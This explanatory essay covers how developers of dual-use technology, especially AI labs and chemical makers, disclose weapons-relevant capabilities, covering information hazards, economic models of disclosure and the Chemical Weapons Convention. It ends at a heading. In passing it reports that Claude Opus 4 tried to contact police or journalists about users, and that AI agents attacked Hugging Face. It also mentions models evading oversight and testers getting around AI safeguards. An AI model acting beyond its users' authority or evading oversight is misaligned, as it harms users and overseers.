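# How developers of dual-use technology disclose weapons-relevant capabilities, and whether a "safety first" norm helps

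## What developers can disclose, and to whom

Dual-use technology has civilian uses but can also help someone make or use weapons. Pesticides, uranium enrichment equipment, DNA synthesis and general-purpose AI models are examples. The companies that build these technologies usually test them more closely than anyone else does, so they are often the first to learn of a dangerous use. Capability disclosure means telling others what a technology can do, whether or not it has harmed anyone.

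In one British case from the 1950s, the civilian and military uses were closely related. Researchers at Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI) discovered in 1952 that a group of compounds were powerful insecticides. ICI began selling one of them, amiton, in 1954 and withdrew it in 1958 because it was far too toxic for farming. According to Discover's *VX Nerve Agent*, the compounds' toxicity drew the interest of British military scientists, and the nerve agent VX came from the same family. A government answer in Hansard (1994), the record of the UK Parliament, states that a government chemical defence site made amiton for ICI under an ordinary contract from 1955 to 1958, and that this work was not part of nerve gas research.

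With a chemical weapons establishment as its supplier, ICI could hardly have hidden the product's toxicity from the government. Most developers have no such link to government, so they know what their technology can do while the people who would have to defend against it do not. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on government control of advanced AI, describes the extreme case, in which a company could train and release a catastrophically dangerous model before officials knew it existed. This gap in knowledge matters most where the threat of retaliation is weak. In *Governance of Dual-Use Technologies*, Harris (2016) points out that biological and computer attacks are hard to trace and generally easier to carry out than to stop, so deterrence works less well against them than against nuclear weapons. Defenders need time to prepare, and often only the developer can warn them early enough.

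### Two meanings of dual use

"Dual use" has two meanings, which lead to different ideas of what a developer should report. European and US export rules apply the term to items with both civilian and military uses. This definition depends on the item itself, so a regulator can put the item on a list. In biology, the usual contrast is between beneficial and harmful use. Harris cites a 2004 report in which the US National Academy of Sciences located the problem in technologies that could serve both human betterment and bioterrorism. In this sense, the user and the setting matter more than the item, and some researchers extend the meaning to accidents. A company could truthfully report that its product is on no military list and still be selling something a terrorist would want.

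What matters for disclosure is the weapons-relevant capability: something a technology can do that would materially help a person or a state cause harm on the scale of a weapon. For AI, the US government tried to write this down in 2023. President Biden's order on AI, *Executive Order 14110* in the Federal Register (2023), defined a "dual-use foundation model". A foundation model is a large, general-purpose AI model that others can adapt to many tasks. It became "dual-use" if it performed well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy, or public health and safety. The order gave three kinds of capability as examples:

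- substantially lowering the barrier for non-experts to design, make, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- enabling powerful cyberattacks by finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, across a wide range of targets;
- evading human control or oversight through deception or concealment.

The last of these describes how a model might behave, whoever is using it, and involves no weapon. NTIA, the US telecommunications agency, adds that the order's definition covered only models with at least tens of billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and that not all foundation models have dual-use capabilities.

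The order, which President Trump rescinded in January 2025, also created a reporting duty for developers. Its June 2026 successor uses a narrower category. The Congressional Research Service, in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), explains that agencies are to identify a "covered frontier model" through classified tests of its cyber capabilities. A model that helped people make pathogens but was poor at hacking would fit the 2023 definition but, on that description, not the 2026 one.

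### Four kinds of content, five audiences

Suppose a developer finds in testing that its new AI model can discover and exploit unknown flaws in widely used software. It could disclose that the capability exists. It could disclose how strong the capability is, with test results and a comparison with what skilled people and older tools can already do. It could explain how the training data, fine-tuning and software built around the model produced the capability. Or it could describe its safeguards, such as monitoring and customer screening, and how well they have withstood attack. Each kind of disclosure can be more or less detailed. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) sets out levels that range from yes-or-no statements about a company's internal tests to details of the methods behind them.

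The possible audiences are government, the firms that the capability threatens (here, software makers and their customers), competitors, independent evaluators and the public. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) proposed in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* that only government should learn how a developer builds its models. Government, independent experts and competitors that contribute information of their own would all receive test results, information about safeguards and evidence of dangerous capabilities. To receive these reports, a government agency would need the security to protect them, the skill to understand them, the authority to act on them and enough independence to act impartially.

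Kolt and colleagues concede that the categories overlap, as their own biosecurity examples show. They would disclose methods for improving a model's biological abilities only to government. They would also give competitors and experts details of the fine-tuning and tools that testers used to draw out dangerous biological abilities. In practice, the two could be nearly the same information.

The same disclosure can therefore help with one audience and do damage with another:

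| What the developer discloses | Whom it helps | Where it can do harm |
|---|---|---|
| That the capability exists | Government and affected firms, which can start preparing | The public, where would-be attackers learn that the goal is within reach |
| How strong it is | Independent evaluators, who can check the claim | Competitors, which may speed up to match it |
| How the developer obtained it | Government, which can estimate when others will have it | Competitors and the public, where others can copy it |
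| What safeguards surround it | Independent evaluators, who can look for holes | The public, where attackers can plan around them |

There is decent evidence that showing safeguards to evaluators helps. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) report in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that a staff member of METR, which evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities. Anthropic and OpenAI also gave British and American government testers non-public versions of their safeguards. The testers found ways around them, and the companies used the findings to make repairs. Publishing the same level of detail could have helped attackers find those weaknesses too.

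The harm from competitors is more of a prediction. Charnock and colleagues worry that if a developer publicly revealed a large shift of computing power to its own internal research, rivals might feel compelled to speed up theirs. They propose giving such figures to regulators, or to outsiders under a confidentiality agreement. But competitors can also be useful recipients, since they may be about to build the same capability. *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), by the Frontier Model Forum, describes an information-sharing agreement that the Forum's members, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, signed in March 2025. The agreement covers flaws in models, threats against them and "capabilities of concern", and recipients may use the information only for safety and security. The Forum, which is the companies' own body, reports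 that the first year led to concrete improvements, but it gives no examples.

### Information hazards

The right-hand column of the table lists information hazards. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines these as risks that arise when the spread of true information causes harm or enables someone to cause it. The most obvious type is the data hazard, which comes from specifics such as a pathogen's genetic sequence or the blueprint of a bomb. An idea hazard can arise without specifics, since Bostrom observes that showing something is possible, as with the nuclear bomb, can make it more likely that someone else will manage it. Even public knowledge can become an attention hazard, because an adversary has many possible ways of doing harm and a worried announcement by experts narrows the search.

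So even the one-sentence disclosure, which looks the safest, has a drawback. Developers need a more specific rule than "more transparency", which doesn't settle what to release or who should have it. They may well be right to tell the public nothing about the method behind a weapons-relevant capability.

Withholding information also carries risks. Bostrom warns that clumsy attempts to suppress information backfire, because an adversary who notices them infers that the information is valuable. He also notes that secrecy has often served the insiders who control it. A developer that says information is too dangerous to disclose may be right, or may be protecting its share price, and outsiders cannot tell which without seeing the information. Bostrom leaves open whether more knowledge makes the world safer.

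The usual answer is to disclose in tiers. At the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), some participants proposed giving different bodies different levels of detail, according to their security clearance or legal mandate. Participants also suggested that the structure of a risk model, meaning the steps that could lead to harm, is often more useful to others and less sensitive than its exact numbers. Tiered disclosure depends on recipients using the information properly and keeping it secure. Kolt and colleagues list misuse by the intended recipients as a hazard, and the Congressional Research Service warns that federal systems full of sensitive model details could become a target. The amiton case suggests a further worry, because the government best placed to understand the pesticide was also seeking a chemical weapon for part of that time. Britain did not give up work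 on offensive chemical weapons until the late 1950s.

### Transparency as a tool of arms control

States faced this problem in arms control long before AI developers did. In *A New Role for Transparency*, Florini (1997) uses "transparency" to mean an actor giving others information about its own activities and capabilities, and she distinguishes three effects. It deters cheating, because a state that expects to be caught is less likely to break a treaty. It reassures others, because an honest actor can prove that it is not misusing what it has. It also reveals information to the companies that disclose it, because a duty to report forces them to find out things about themselves that they would never otherwise have looked for.

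Florini thought the older strategy of denying suspect buyers dangerous goods was becoming unworkable because thousands of firms sold materials with both peaceful and military uses. She proposed that producers record the dual-use content of their products and where those products go. Legitimate trade would continue openly, so anyone hiding a purchase would stand out.

Florini's best evidence comes from pollution reporting. A US law of 1986 required manufacturers to report each year how much of certain toxic chemicals they released, and the government published the reports in a database, the Toxics Release Inventory. The law set no new limits, but reported releases from the facilities it covered fell by 44 per cent from 1988 to the mid-1990s, while production of the chemicals rose by 18 per cent. Some companies cut releases because they discovered they were wasting money, and others because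 they feared angry neighbours. Florini acknowledges serious under-reporting, and nobody checked the reports against independent measurements, so part of the fall may not have happened.

Florini saw that the analogy with pollution is weak in one respect, because nobody wants pollution but some people want to buy weapons. A description of a weapons-relevant capability might therefore be useful to a terrorist, as a figure for tonnes of solvent released would not. Her scheme avoids most of this danger because it discloses who holds a technology and who buys it, but not how to turn it into a weapon. It does not directly restrain those determined to conceal their activities, and she accepts that a voluntary version could create false confidence.

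Part of her argument applies to developers almost unchanged. She wanted a new norm under which the law would require producers to know what harm their products might do and to share that knowledge, so they could no longer plead ignorance. Producers would therefore have to look for dangerous uses as part of their work.

### Capability disclosure and incident reporting

Incident reporting means telling others about an event that caused or nearly caused harm. It is easy to confuse with capability disclosure, and a government that sets up only incident reporting will miss much of what developers know about weapons-relevant capabilities. If a developer learns in its own laboratory that a model could help someone make a nerve agent, it has no incident to report because nothing has happened yet. OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* similarly distinguishes AI "incidents", which are actual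 harms, from AI "hazards", which are potential dangers.

The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes incident reporting from sharing information about capabilities. A company sends an incident report to an authority after a specific event, usually because a law requires it. Companies share information about capabilities continuously and in several directions, often by choice, and they stop if they expect to be punished for it. The Forum therefore warns against rules that would make voluntary sharing trigger a duty to report. Its members would have to file those reports, so they have an interest in keeping the duty narrow. The concern is still reasonable, because a company that fears every candid remark will become a regulatory filing has good reason to make fewer of them.

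Existing records mostly cover harm that has already occurred. In 2024 Kolt and colleagues counted more than 2,000 reports in the public AI Incident Database, which covered tangible harms from AI systems already in use and left out anticipated risks and near misses.

### What a "safety first" norm would require

A norm is a standard of behaviour that members of a group hold one another to. A legislature writes a law, and courts or regulators enforce it, even against people who disagree with it. A company's own policy is weaker than either, because the company can rewrite it. For example, Google DeepMind's safety framework says that the company will "aim to share" information with government if a model poses a serious risk that it has not reduced. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave that commitment half marks because its wording is vague. Google DeepMind could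 drop the commitment without breaking any law, and whether it would face other consequences depends on whether a norm exists.

A safety-first norm is a shared expectation among innovators that safety comes before speed and profit, and that those who break the norm lose standing. They might lose customers, for example, or researchers might turn down their job offers. Florini notes that new norms do not emerge spontaneously and that international ones often take concerted effort over long periods.

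*Responsible Artificial Intelligence Research and Innovation for International Peace and Security* (Boulanin, Brockmann and Richards, 2020) offers a starting list of what the norm would require of AI researchers and engineers day to day: very high safety standards, methods for assessing a technology's impact in advance, fail-safe mechanisms, and caution in publishing findings. A company with a dual-use product would have people skilled at finding weapons uses search for them before release. If they found one, the company would first tell those who can fix the problem or defend against it and tell the public later, a practice known as coordinated disclosure. It would restrict the product to chosen users, or hold it back, until some defence was in place. It would also let outsiders check its account without giving them instructions for the weapons use.

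All of this takes money or time, and a rival that skips it may get to market first. Boulanin and colleagues concede that responsible innovation lacks harmonised means of enforcement. Without such enforcement, it is hard to tell whether a developer is following the norm when safety and profit favour the same action. A company that announces an alarming capability may be warning the public, advertising its product, or both. Better evidence comes from cases in which disclosure left the developer worse off, or in which a developer kept quiet and its peers had the chance to object.

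## Why developers keep quiet about weapons-relevant capabilities

When a developer reports a weapons-relevant capability, it bears most of the drawbacks, while most of the benefit goes to others, such as the hospitals and water companies that gain time to prepare. The best evidence about these drawbacks concerns AI companies, and some of the obstacles they faced in 2024 have since shrunk.

### What a company risks by telling

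A company that sends test results to a government agency loses control over who reads them, and it may doubt that the agency's security is as good as its own. Kolt and colleagues note that descriptions of a new model, or logs of incidents, could end up helping competitors. The US Freedom of Information Act exempts trade secrets, but a company has to trust officials to apply the exemption. The industry still wanted reassurance in June 2026, when Chris Meserole told a House subcommittee that companies need to know when information they volunteer might become public (*Testimony of Chris Meserole*, 2026). Meserole runs the Frontier Model Forum, so he was describing his own members' concerns. A report on a dangerous capability could avoid much of the risk by leaving out the model's architecture and training methods, which a rival would most like to steal, but Kolt and colleagues want government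 to have those details as well.

Candour can also make a product look worse than its rivals. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025), by Egan, Michaels and Withers for the think tank CNAS, gives the example of Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4. Anthropic disclosed that when testers' prompts encouraged the model to take initiative, it often tried to contact the police or journalists about serious misconduct by users. The company was criticised for this, but other testers then tried similar scenarios on competing models and found that several sometimes did the same. Anthropic had taken the blame for a common behaviour because it had looked for it and published what it found. The behaviour was unrelated to weapons, and it is unclear whether the criticism cost Anthropic any sales, but a report about weapons would invite the same unfair comparison. Kolt and colleagues suggest removing developers' names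 from reports that go to competitors and outside experts, though they admit that the tests themselves may reveal who ran them.

Lawyers worry that a written finding can become evidence. Many lawsuits depend on what the defendant knew, and a dated test report is a record of that. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI after AI agents running on its experimental models attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the state argues that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI tested "models it knew to be dangerous" in a flawed environment. OpenAI responded that the case targets a problem faced by "every major AI lab", as summarised in The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026).

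Florida had already sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, over risks to users. The state's Attorney General accuses the company of "suppressing internal safety warnings". According to the University of Auckland's *Is OpenAI putting profit over public safety?* (2026), he alleges that OpenAI's own documents had contained warnings since at least 2023 that its model could coach people to commit crimes.

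Florida accuses OpenAI of concealment, and neither state is suing the company for having disclosed a capability. This suggests that a company is in the worst position if it writes down a danger, says nothing, and someone later gets hurt. A cautious lawyer could conclude that the company should disclose what it finds, or that it should avoid finding anything. Kolt and colleagues fear the second response, and warn that a legal duty to disclose test results may deter some developers from testing rigorously.

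Some evidence suggests that lawyers give this kind of advice. Egan and colleagues report that one frontier developer's lawyers advised it not to work with government to assess chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive risks, because of possible liability and regulation. Their source is one unnamed participant in a private roundtable, so the advice may not be common.

Critics can also use a company's published promises against it. Fortune (2026) reported a claim by the Midas Project, a watchdog group, that OpenAI had broken California's AI safety law when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. The group read OpenAI's own safety framework as requiring extra safeguards for a model with such strong hacking abilities. OpenAI replied that the safeguards apply only if the model can also operate independently for long periods, which it believes this one cannot do, but it conceded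 that the wording was "ambiguous". California requires frontier developers to publish a framework, so they can't avoid such claims by publishing nothing, but they have a reason to write vaguely.

Developers also fear how officials will respond. Officials could delay a release, restrict exports or even classify the technology, as the US government did with a privately developed method of enriching uranium with lasers. A coalition of 15 states demanded explanations from OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. A warning would probably provoke less reaction than an actual attack, but a company deciding whether to volunteer bad news will still notice how quickly the demands multiplied.

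Developers face some of the costs before any official hears of the finding. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to add safeguards once their models reach certain levels of capability. Egan and colleagues point out that both companies have already had to strengthen their biosecurity protections, and they expect future models to need more expensive safeguards or delayed releases while competition remains intense. Under such a policy, a company must spend money once a test shows that its model has reached one of these levels.

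### Legal and practical barriers

The law may hinder even a developer who is willing to disclose. For example, an AI model might work out nuclear secrets from public information. US law makes it a crime to receive or mishandle such secrets without authorisation, and it is unsettled how that applies to someone who obtains them by prompting a model. Checking a result can also be illegal, because the surest way to prove that a model has designed a working controlled substance is to make it.

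A company with a government partner can leave the most sensitive work to people with security clearances. Egan and colleagues note, for example, that Anthropic has worked since early 2024 with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency responsible for US nuclear weapons, to assess the nuclear risks of its models. An independent researcher who comes across a weapons-relevant capability usually has no such partner.

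Antitrust law also restricts what competitors may tell one another, and in 2024 AI companies did not know whether sharing capability test results would break it. In 2014, US authorities had assured companies that sharing information about cyber threats would not normally raise antitrust concerns. Disclosing a new capability is a harder case because it also gives competitors information about the developer's next product.

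This obstacle has shrunk for the largest companies. According to *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, members of the Frontier Model Forum spent a year working out with their lawyers what they could share before they signed the agreement in March 2025. The Forum's later *Progress Update* reports that members have shared information in the categories the agreement covers, which include capabilities related to chemical, biological and nuclear threats. The examples it names are security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) and safety protocols. None is a finding about what a new model can do, the information companies have most reason to guard.

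The law remains unclear. CNAS's *Who Will Make Money on AI?* recommended in May 2026 that the government define when AI companies may share safety information, and Meserole asked for similar guidance on antitrust and export controls a month later. The six members of the Forum have built a private arrangement they consider safe, but a developer outside it would have to build its own. It might also wait for its rivals to disclose first. Kolt and colleagues observe that developers may not want to expose themselves without an assurance that competitors will do the same, a problem that gets worse when they are racing to build the same thing.

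Employees and contracted testers may know what the company won't disclose, but in 2024 many of them had signed non-disclosure agreements. General whistleblower laws gave them little protection, because these laws mostly cover reports of illegal conduct, and building a dangerous model is not usually illegal. That year, anonymous OpenAI employees complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission that their contracts required them to give up whistleblower payments and tell the company about any contact with regulators. OpenAI released former employees from these terms after a public backlash, according to Egan and colleagues. In September 2025, California passed a law that protects whistleblowers at frontier AI companies. A federal bill would protect those who report a serious danger even if nobody has broken a law, but it had made no progress by November 2025.

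Finally, someone who wanted to report a finding voluntarily in 2024 had no obvious place to send it. Until its repeal, President Biden's executive order sent compulsory reports to a bureau of the US Commerce Department. Researchers proposed a government clearinghouse for voluntary ones.

The main point of contact is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the Commerce Department. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in 2024 to give its predecessor access to new models before release, and Meserole testified that many frontier developers now have voluntary channels to the government. This is an improvement for large companies, which know whom to contact, but it is fragile. Egan and colleagues stress that CAISI depends on good relations with the companies it tests, and they estimate its 2025 budget at only $10–20 million.

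### Why silence should give a company away

Developers have many reasons to say nothing, but economists have a well-known argument that silence should not work. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of it in 1981. They considered a seller that knows the quality of its product and can prove it at no cost. The seller may stay silent but cannot lie, because buyers can check whatever it tells them.

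Suppose the quality of AI developers' safeguards ranges from 0 to 100, with every value equally likely, and customers value each developer at the quality they expect. If every developer stayed silent, customers would expect the average, 50, so every developer above 50 would prove its quality. The silent developers would then all be between 0 and 50, and customers would expect 25 from them. That would give developers above 25 a reason to disclose, which would lower the expectation for the rest to 12.5. This would continue until only developers at the very bottom, who gain nothing by disclosing, stayed silent. Economists call this unravelling. If it always happened, governments would need to punish lying but would not need to require disclosure.

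At a summit in Seoul in 2024, Google agreed to report publicly what its AI systems could do and how outside groups had been involved in assessing their risks. Egan and colleagues recount that in 2025 the company published only a brief document about Gemini 2.5 Pro, three weeks after launch, and took more than a month to provide a fuller safety evaluation. The critics included 60 British parliamentarians. Google's promise made the delay conspicuous because people knew that a document was due.

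### When silence works

The argument fails if disclosure is expensive. Robert Verrecchia showed this in 1983 by adding a fixed cost, which can stand for legal exposure, lost secrets or the price of an outside audit. If the cost is *c*, a developer with safeguards of quality *x* gets *x* − *c* when it discloses. When it stays silent, it gets the quality customers expect of silent developers.

Let *x*\* be the quality at which a developer does equally well either way. Everyone below *x*\* stays silent, so customers expect *x*\*/2 from a silent developer. At the dividing line the two options are worth the same:

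*x*\* − *c* = *x*\*/2, and therefore *x*\* = 2*c*.

With a cost of 10, the unravelling starts as before but soon runs out. Customers begin by expecting 50 from silence, so developers above 60 disclose. That lowers the expectation to 30, and those above 40 follow. The line continues to fall, to 30 and then 25, and settles at 20. At higher costs it settles sooner:

| Cost of disclosure (*c*) | Who discloses | Share that discloses | Quality customers expect from a silent developer |
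|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Those above 20 | 80% | 10 |
| 30 | Those above 60 | 40% | 30 |
| 50 | Nobody | 0% | 50 |

When the cost of proving its safeguards' quality is 30, a developer with safeguards of 55 keeps quiet, even though they are much better than customers assume. Proof would leave the developer with 25, less than the 30 it gets by staying silent. When the cost is 50, even the best developer gains nothing by offering proof, and customers learn nothing from a developer's silence.

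A safe harbour is a legal promise not to punish people for what their reports reveal. Kolt and colleagues propose one for AI developers, modelled on existing provisions in environmental and financial regulation. In the example, if fear of lawsuits accounts for 20 of the 30 points of cost and a safe harbour removes them, the share of developers that disclose rises from 40 to 80 per cent.

The change would leave every developer with safeguards below 40 worse off. For example, a developer with safeguards of 35 used to get 30 by staying silent, because it couldn't be told apart from companies with better safeguards. It now gets 10 if it stays silent and 25 if it discloses. Companies with weak safeguards therefore have a reason to oppose a safe harbour that companies with strong ones would want. The safe harbour should protect only the act of reporting, because excusing any later harm would give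 developers less reason to build good safeguards.

The example assumes that every developer loses the same amount by disclosing, which probably understates the problem. In practice the worst findings probably carry the greatest legal risk, so developers have the most reason to keep quiet about the findings defenders most need to know. The example also includes only what customers think of the developer. A warning might save a hospital from an attack, but the developer has no reason to count that benefit unless the company shares in it.

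Unravelling can fail even when disclosure is free. In 1985 Ronald Dye pointed out that outsiders may not know whether a company has anything to disclose. A silent developer may be hiding a bad result, or it may never have run the test. Suppose only half of the developers in the example have tested their safeguards, and the rest cannot prove that they haven't. Because many silent developers are untested, customers will expect a result of about 41 from a silent developer, and those that have tested will disclose only results above that. If nine in ten have tested, the threshold falls to about 24.

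Dye's point matters a great deal for weapons-relevant capabilities because customers can see whether a coding assistant writes good code, but not whether its maker tested whether it could help make nerve agents. If a company uses a model only internally, outsiders may not even know that the model exists. Requiring developers to test, or at least to state which tests they had run, would make silence more revealing even if the results stayed confidential. A duty to disclose results without a duty to test could have the opposite effect, because a developer could comply by not testing.

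Buyers also need to be able to check what developers tell them. Egan and colleagues argue that only people with government expertise and classified data can thoroughly assess the most serious weapons risks. An ordinary customer cannot tell a careful biological evaluation from a careless one, so a developer gains less from doing a careful one.

### One capability, two audiences

Everyone prefers better safeguards, but people disagree about whether stronger capabilities are good. A model that is very good at finding flaws in software will attract security firms and alarm regulators. Unravelling depends on everyone agreeing which news is good. If a developer cares mainly about customers, it will announce a strong capability, and silence will suggest that its model is weak. If it cares mainly about regulators, it will hurry to show that its model is harmless, and silence will suggest that the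 model is dangerous. If it cares about both equally, silence could mean either, so neither audience can conclude much from it.

The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex is an example. The ability to work alone for long periods helps sell a coding model, but under OpenAI's reading of its own framework, that ability would also have triggered the extra safeguards. A developer in that position wants customers to believe the model is highly independent and regulators to believe it is not independent enough to require those safeguards. The temptation to understate the ability is stronger when the threshold is fixed, because a company gains from a result just below it.

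Developers can give customers performance scores and share test results confidentially with the government. This can be honest, since some details are too dangerous to publish. But it works only if the test results stay confidential, so uncertainty about public-records law discourages companies that would otherwise be willing to share them. It also means that customers see only the favorable information.

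### What developers gain by speaking

Developers sometimes disclose these capabilities, and they can have good commercial reasons to do so. CNAS expects governments and businesses to be more cautious buyers of AI than consumers, so a company that sells to them may win contracts by showing that it understands its product's dangers. Disclosure brings less reward in consumer markets, where buyers know less about the product and some of the harm falls on other people. When a company builds a model purely for its own use, there are no buyers to reassure. CNAS therefore recommends requiring developers to disclose some severe risks to government, especially those from internal use.

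Speaking early can also give a company influence over the rules. Officials who are new to a technology depend on those who understand it, and the first company to brief them can affect which tests they adopt and what they count as dangerous. OpenAI and Anthropic both told the White House in 2025 that they supported voluntary information sharing. They may well have believed in it, but a voluntary system that seems to work also weakens the case for a compulsory one. Egan and colleagues want the government to prepare a compulsory scheme in case the voluntary one fails, which would give companies another reason to cooperate.

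The strongest public reason to disclose is that it gives defenders time. Egan and colleagues observe that once a leading model shows a new ability, cheaper, foreign or openly available models reliably gain it soon afterwards. Restricting access to one model therefore only postpones the danger, and defenders need to use the delay to repair software or prepare medical defences. Companies share some of this benefit, because their customers run the software that attackers would target and a disaster caused by one developer could bring harsh regulation for all of them.

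Many people nevertheless suspect that warnings are marketing, which is reasonable because calling a product dangerous can also advertise its power. Warnings about AI in general deserve particular caution. In 2015 Altman called AI "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", and OpenAI went on to become one of its leading developers. Such a statement reveals no trade secrets and nothing about a particular product, so it avoids nearly all the problems that make real disclosure difficult. Altman may have been sincere, but defenders can't learn from his statement what to prepare for.

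A specific warning is easier to test. Outsiders can ask whether independent evaluators reproduced the result, whether the company gave up sales because of it, and how it compares with the existing trend. Meserole told Congress that the hacking abilities of the newest models were in line with long-term progress and should not have surprised anyone. A company that presented an expected improvement as a sudden leap would deserve some scepticism, though the improvement could still be dangerous. A confidential warning to the government is harder to dismiss as advertising because customers never hear it, but the public never hears it either, so the company gets little credit for it.

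## Chemical makers and the Chemical Weapons Convention

Companies often withhold information because they fear losing trade secrets or because their rivals might disclose nothing in return. The chemical industry faced both problems in the 1980s, when governments were negotiating a ban on chemical weapons. Many ordinary plants could make such weapons or their ingredients, so a ban would be hard to trust without outside inspections. The industry came to support the Chemical Weapons Convention, which requires companies to report on their chemicals and admit international inspectors.

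The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect on 29 April 1997, bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), an international body in The Hague, receives reports and sends inspectors.

### From opposition to support

According to the Office of Technology Assessment's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1993), written by technical advisers to the US Congress, part of the US chemical industry made chemical weapons in the First World War and then lobbied the Senate against the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which banned the use of such weapons. The United States did not ratify the protocol until 1975. By then, public anger over napalm and the herbicide Agent Orange in Vietnam had convinced manufacturers that military work could badly damage their reputation.

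In 1978 the Chemical Manufacturers Association (CMA), the industry's main US trade association, began to support a worldwide ban on chemical weapons. Its members no longer made them, so they had no business to lose. They would also rather help write a treaty than have one imposed on them. Executives from ten large companies met regularly with US officials to discuss the negotiations.

At a conference in Canberra in September 1989, diplomats met representatives of about 95 per cent of the world's chemical production capacity. Trade associations from the United States, Australia, Canada, Japan and Western Europe pledged to work with governments toward a ban on chemical weapons. In the Los Angeles Times' *Chemical Makers Back Effort on Arms*, Australia's chief industry delegate called this the first time the global industry had made a statement "on anything". An international industry group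 then met regularly in Geneva to advise the negotiators and helped shape the procedures for inspecting commercial plants.

Countries in the negotiations also tested those procedures in more than 200 trial inspections at their own government and industrial sites. By 1993 the United States had held seven, two of them simulations. The first was at a West Virginia chemical plant in February 1989. The company estimated that it spent 100 hours of work and $10,000, but industry representatives doubted the estimate because a real inspection would involve foreigners and probably different procedures. A year later, officials rehearsed the whole process at a plant in Baltimore, from the first declaration to an agreement on what inspectors could see. A third trial, at a Monsanto herbicide plant in Louisiana, tested an inspection prompted by suspicion of cheating.

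In June 1991 the CMA and its foreign counterparts asked for every plant that could make chemical weapons or their ingredients to be subject to random inspection. The draft treaty concentrated on plants, mostly in Western countries, that made particular dual-use chemicals, and the associations wanted to spread the burden more evenly. The negotiators accepted only part of this proposal. The US government had liked the idea at first but then worried about exposing its own secret military sites, and some developing countries wanted to protect their young chemical industries.

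### Who has to report

The treaty bans any toxic chemical made for use as a weapon, including chemicals nobody has invented yet. To decide who must report, it sorts known chemicals into three lists, called schedules. The OPCW's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (2025) explains the criteria:

- Schedule 1 covers chemicals developed or used mainly as weapons, with little or no peaceful purpose. The nerve agent VX is one. A country may keep no more than one tonne in total, for medicine, research and defence.
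- Schedule 2 covers chemicals that could help make weapons but have some legitimate uses, and that industry does not make in large quantities. Amiton, the pesticide that ICI withdrew in 1958, is on this list.
- Schedule 3 covers chemicals that could help make weapons but that industry makes in large quantities for ordinary products.

A fourth category, "other chemical production facilities", covers plants that make large amounts of unlisted organic chemicals. They matter because a government could switch some of them to weapons production. Plants that make only explosives or pure hydrocarbons, such as oil refineries, do not have to report.

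For commercial plants, the main thresholds are as follows:

| Category | Yearly amount that triggers a declaration | Yearly amount that allows routine inspection | Notice of inspection | Longest normal visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 2 | 1 kg, 100 kg or 1 tonne, depending on the chemical | 10 kg, 1 tonne or 10 tonnes | 48 hours | 96 hours |
| Schedule 3 | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes | 120 hours | 24 hours |
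| Other facilities | 200 tonnes, or 30 tonnes if the chemical contains phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | 200 tonnes | 120 hours | 24 hours |

The treaty binds governments, so each country needs its own law to bind companies. US regulations, published in the Federal Register (1999), apply the treaty's duties to businesses and individuals. A company reports to a "national authority" in its government, which sends the information to the OPCW. In the United States, the Commerce Department deals with industry. Britain's national authority is part of the energy ministry, according to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act*.

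### One plant's year

Suppose a plant in Ohio expects its 2026 output to be 12 tonnes of a Schedule 2 ingredient with a 1-tonne reporting threshold, 150 tonnes of a Schedule 3 chemical, and 900 tonnes of unlisted organic chemicals.

The plant first sends the Commerce Department its forecasts for the two scheduled chemicals. The United States must send the forecasts to the OPCW at least 60 days before the year begins. The deadline for 2026 was 1 November 2025, and the OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026) records that the actual US declaration arrived on 29 October. The plant does not have to forecast its unscheduled chemicals.

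If a customer orders 3 more tonnes of a Schedule 2 chemical in June, the plant must report the extra production at least five days before it begins. This rule is harder on small firms that make batches to order, because they often cannot predict a year's production.

After the year ends, the plant reports how much of the Schedule 2 chemical it made (15 tonnes), processed, used, imported and exported. For the Schedule 3 chemical, it reports production, imports and exports. For the other 900 tonnes, it gives its location, its main activities and a broad range for total output, without naming the chemicals. The United States must send all this to the OPCW within 90 days of the year's end, by 31 March 2027.

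The 15 tonnes is above the 10-tonne inspection threshold for that chemical, so inspectors can visit the plant up to twice a year. The 150 tonnes of the Schedule 3 chemical would not have been enough to allow an inspection, but the 900 tonnes of unlisted chemicals would have made the plant eligible for random selection.

On their first visit, the inspectors judge how easily someone could use the plant to make weapons, which affects how often they return. They examine equipment, take samples and check records to find out whether the plant is making a banned agent, whether the quantities fit its declared business, and whether any of the chemical has gone elsewhere. None of this reveals how to make a weapon, and the detailed figures go to governments and the OPCW rather than the public.

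### Protecting trade secrets

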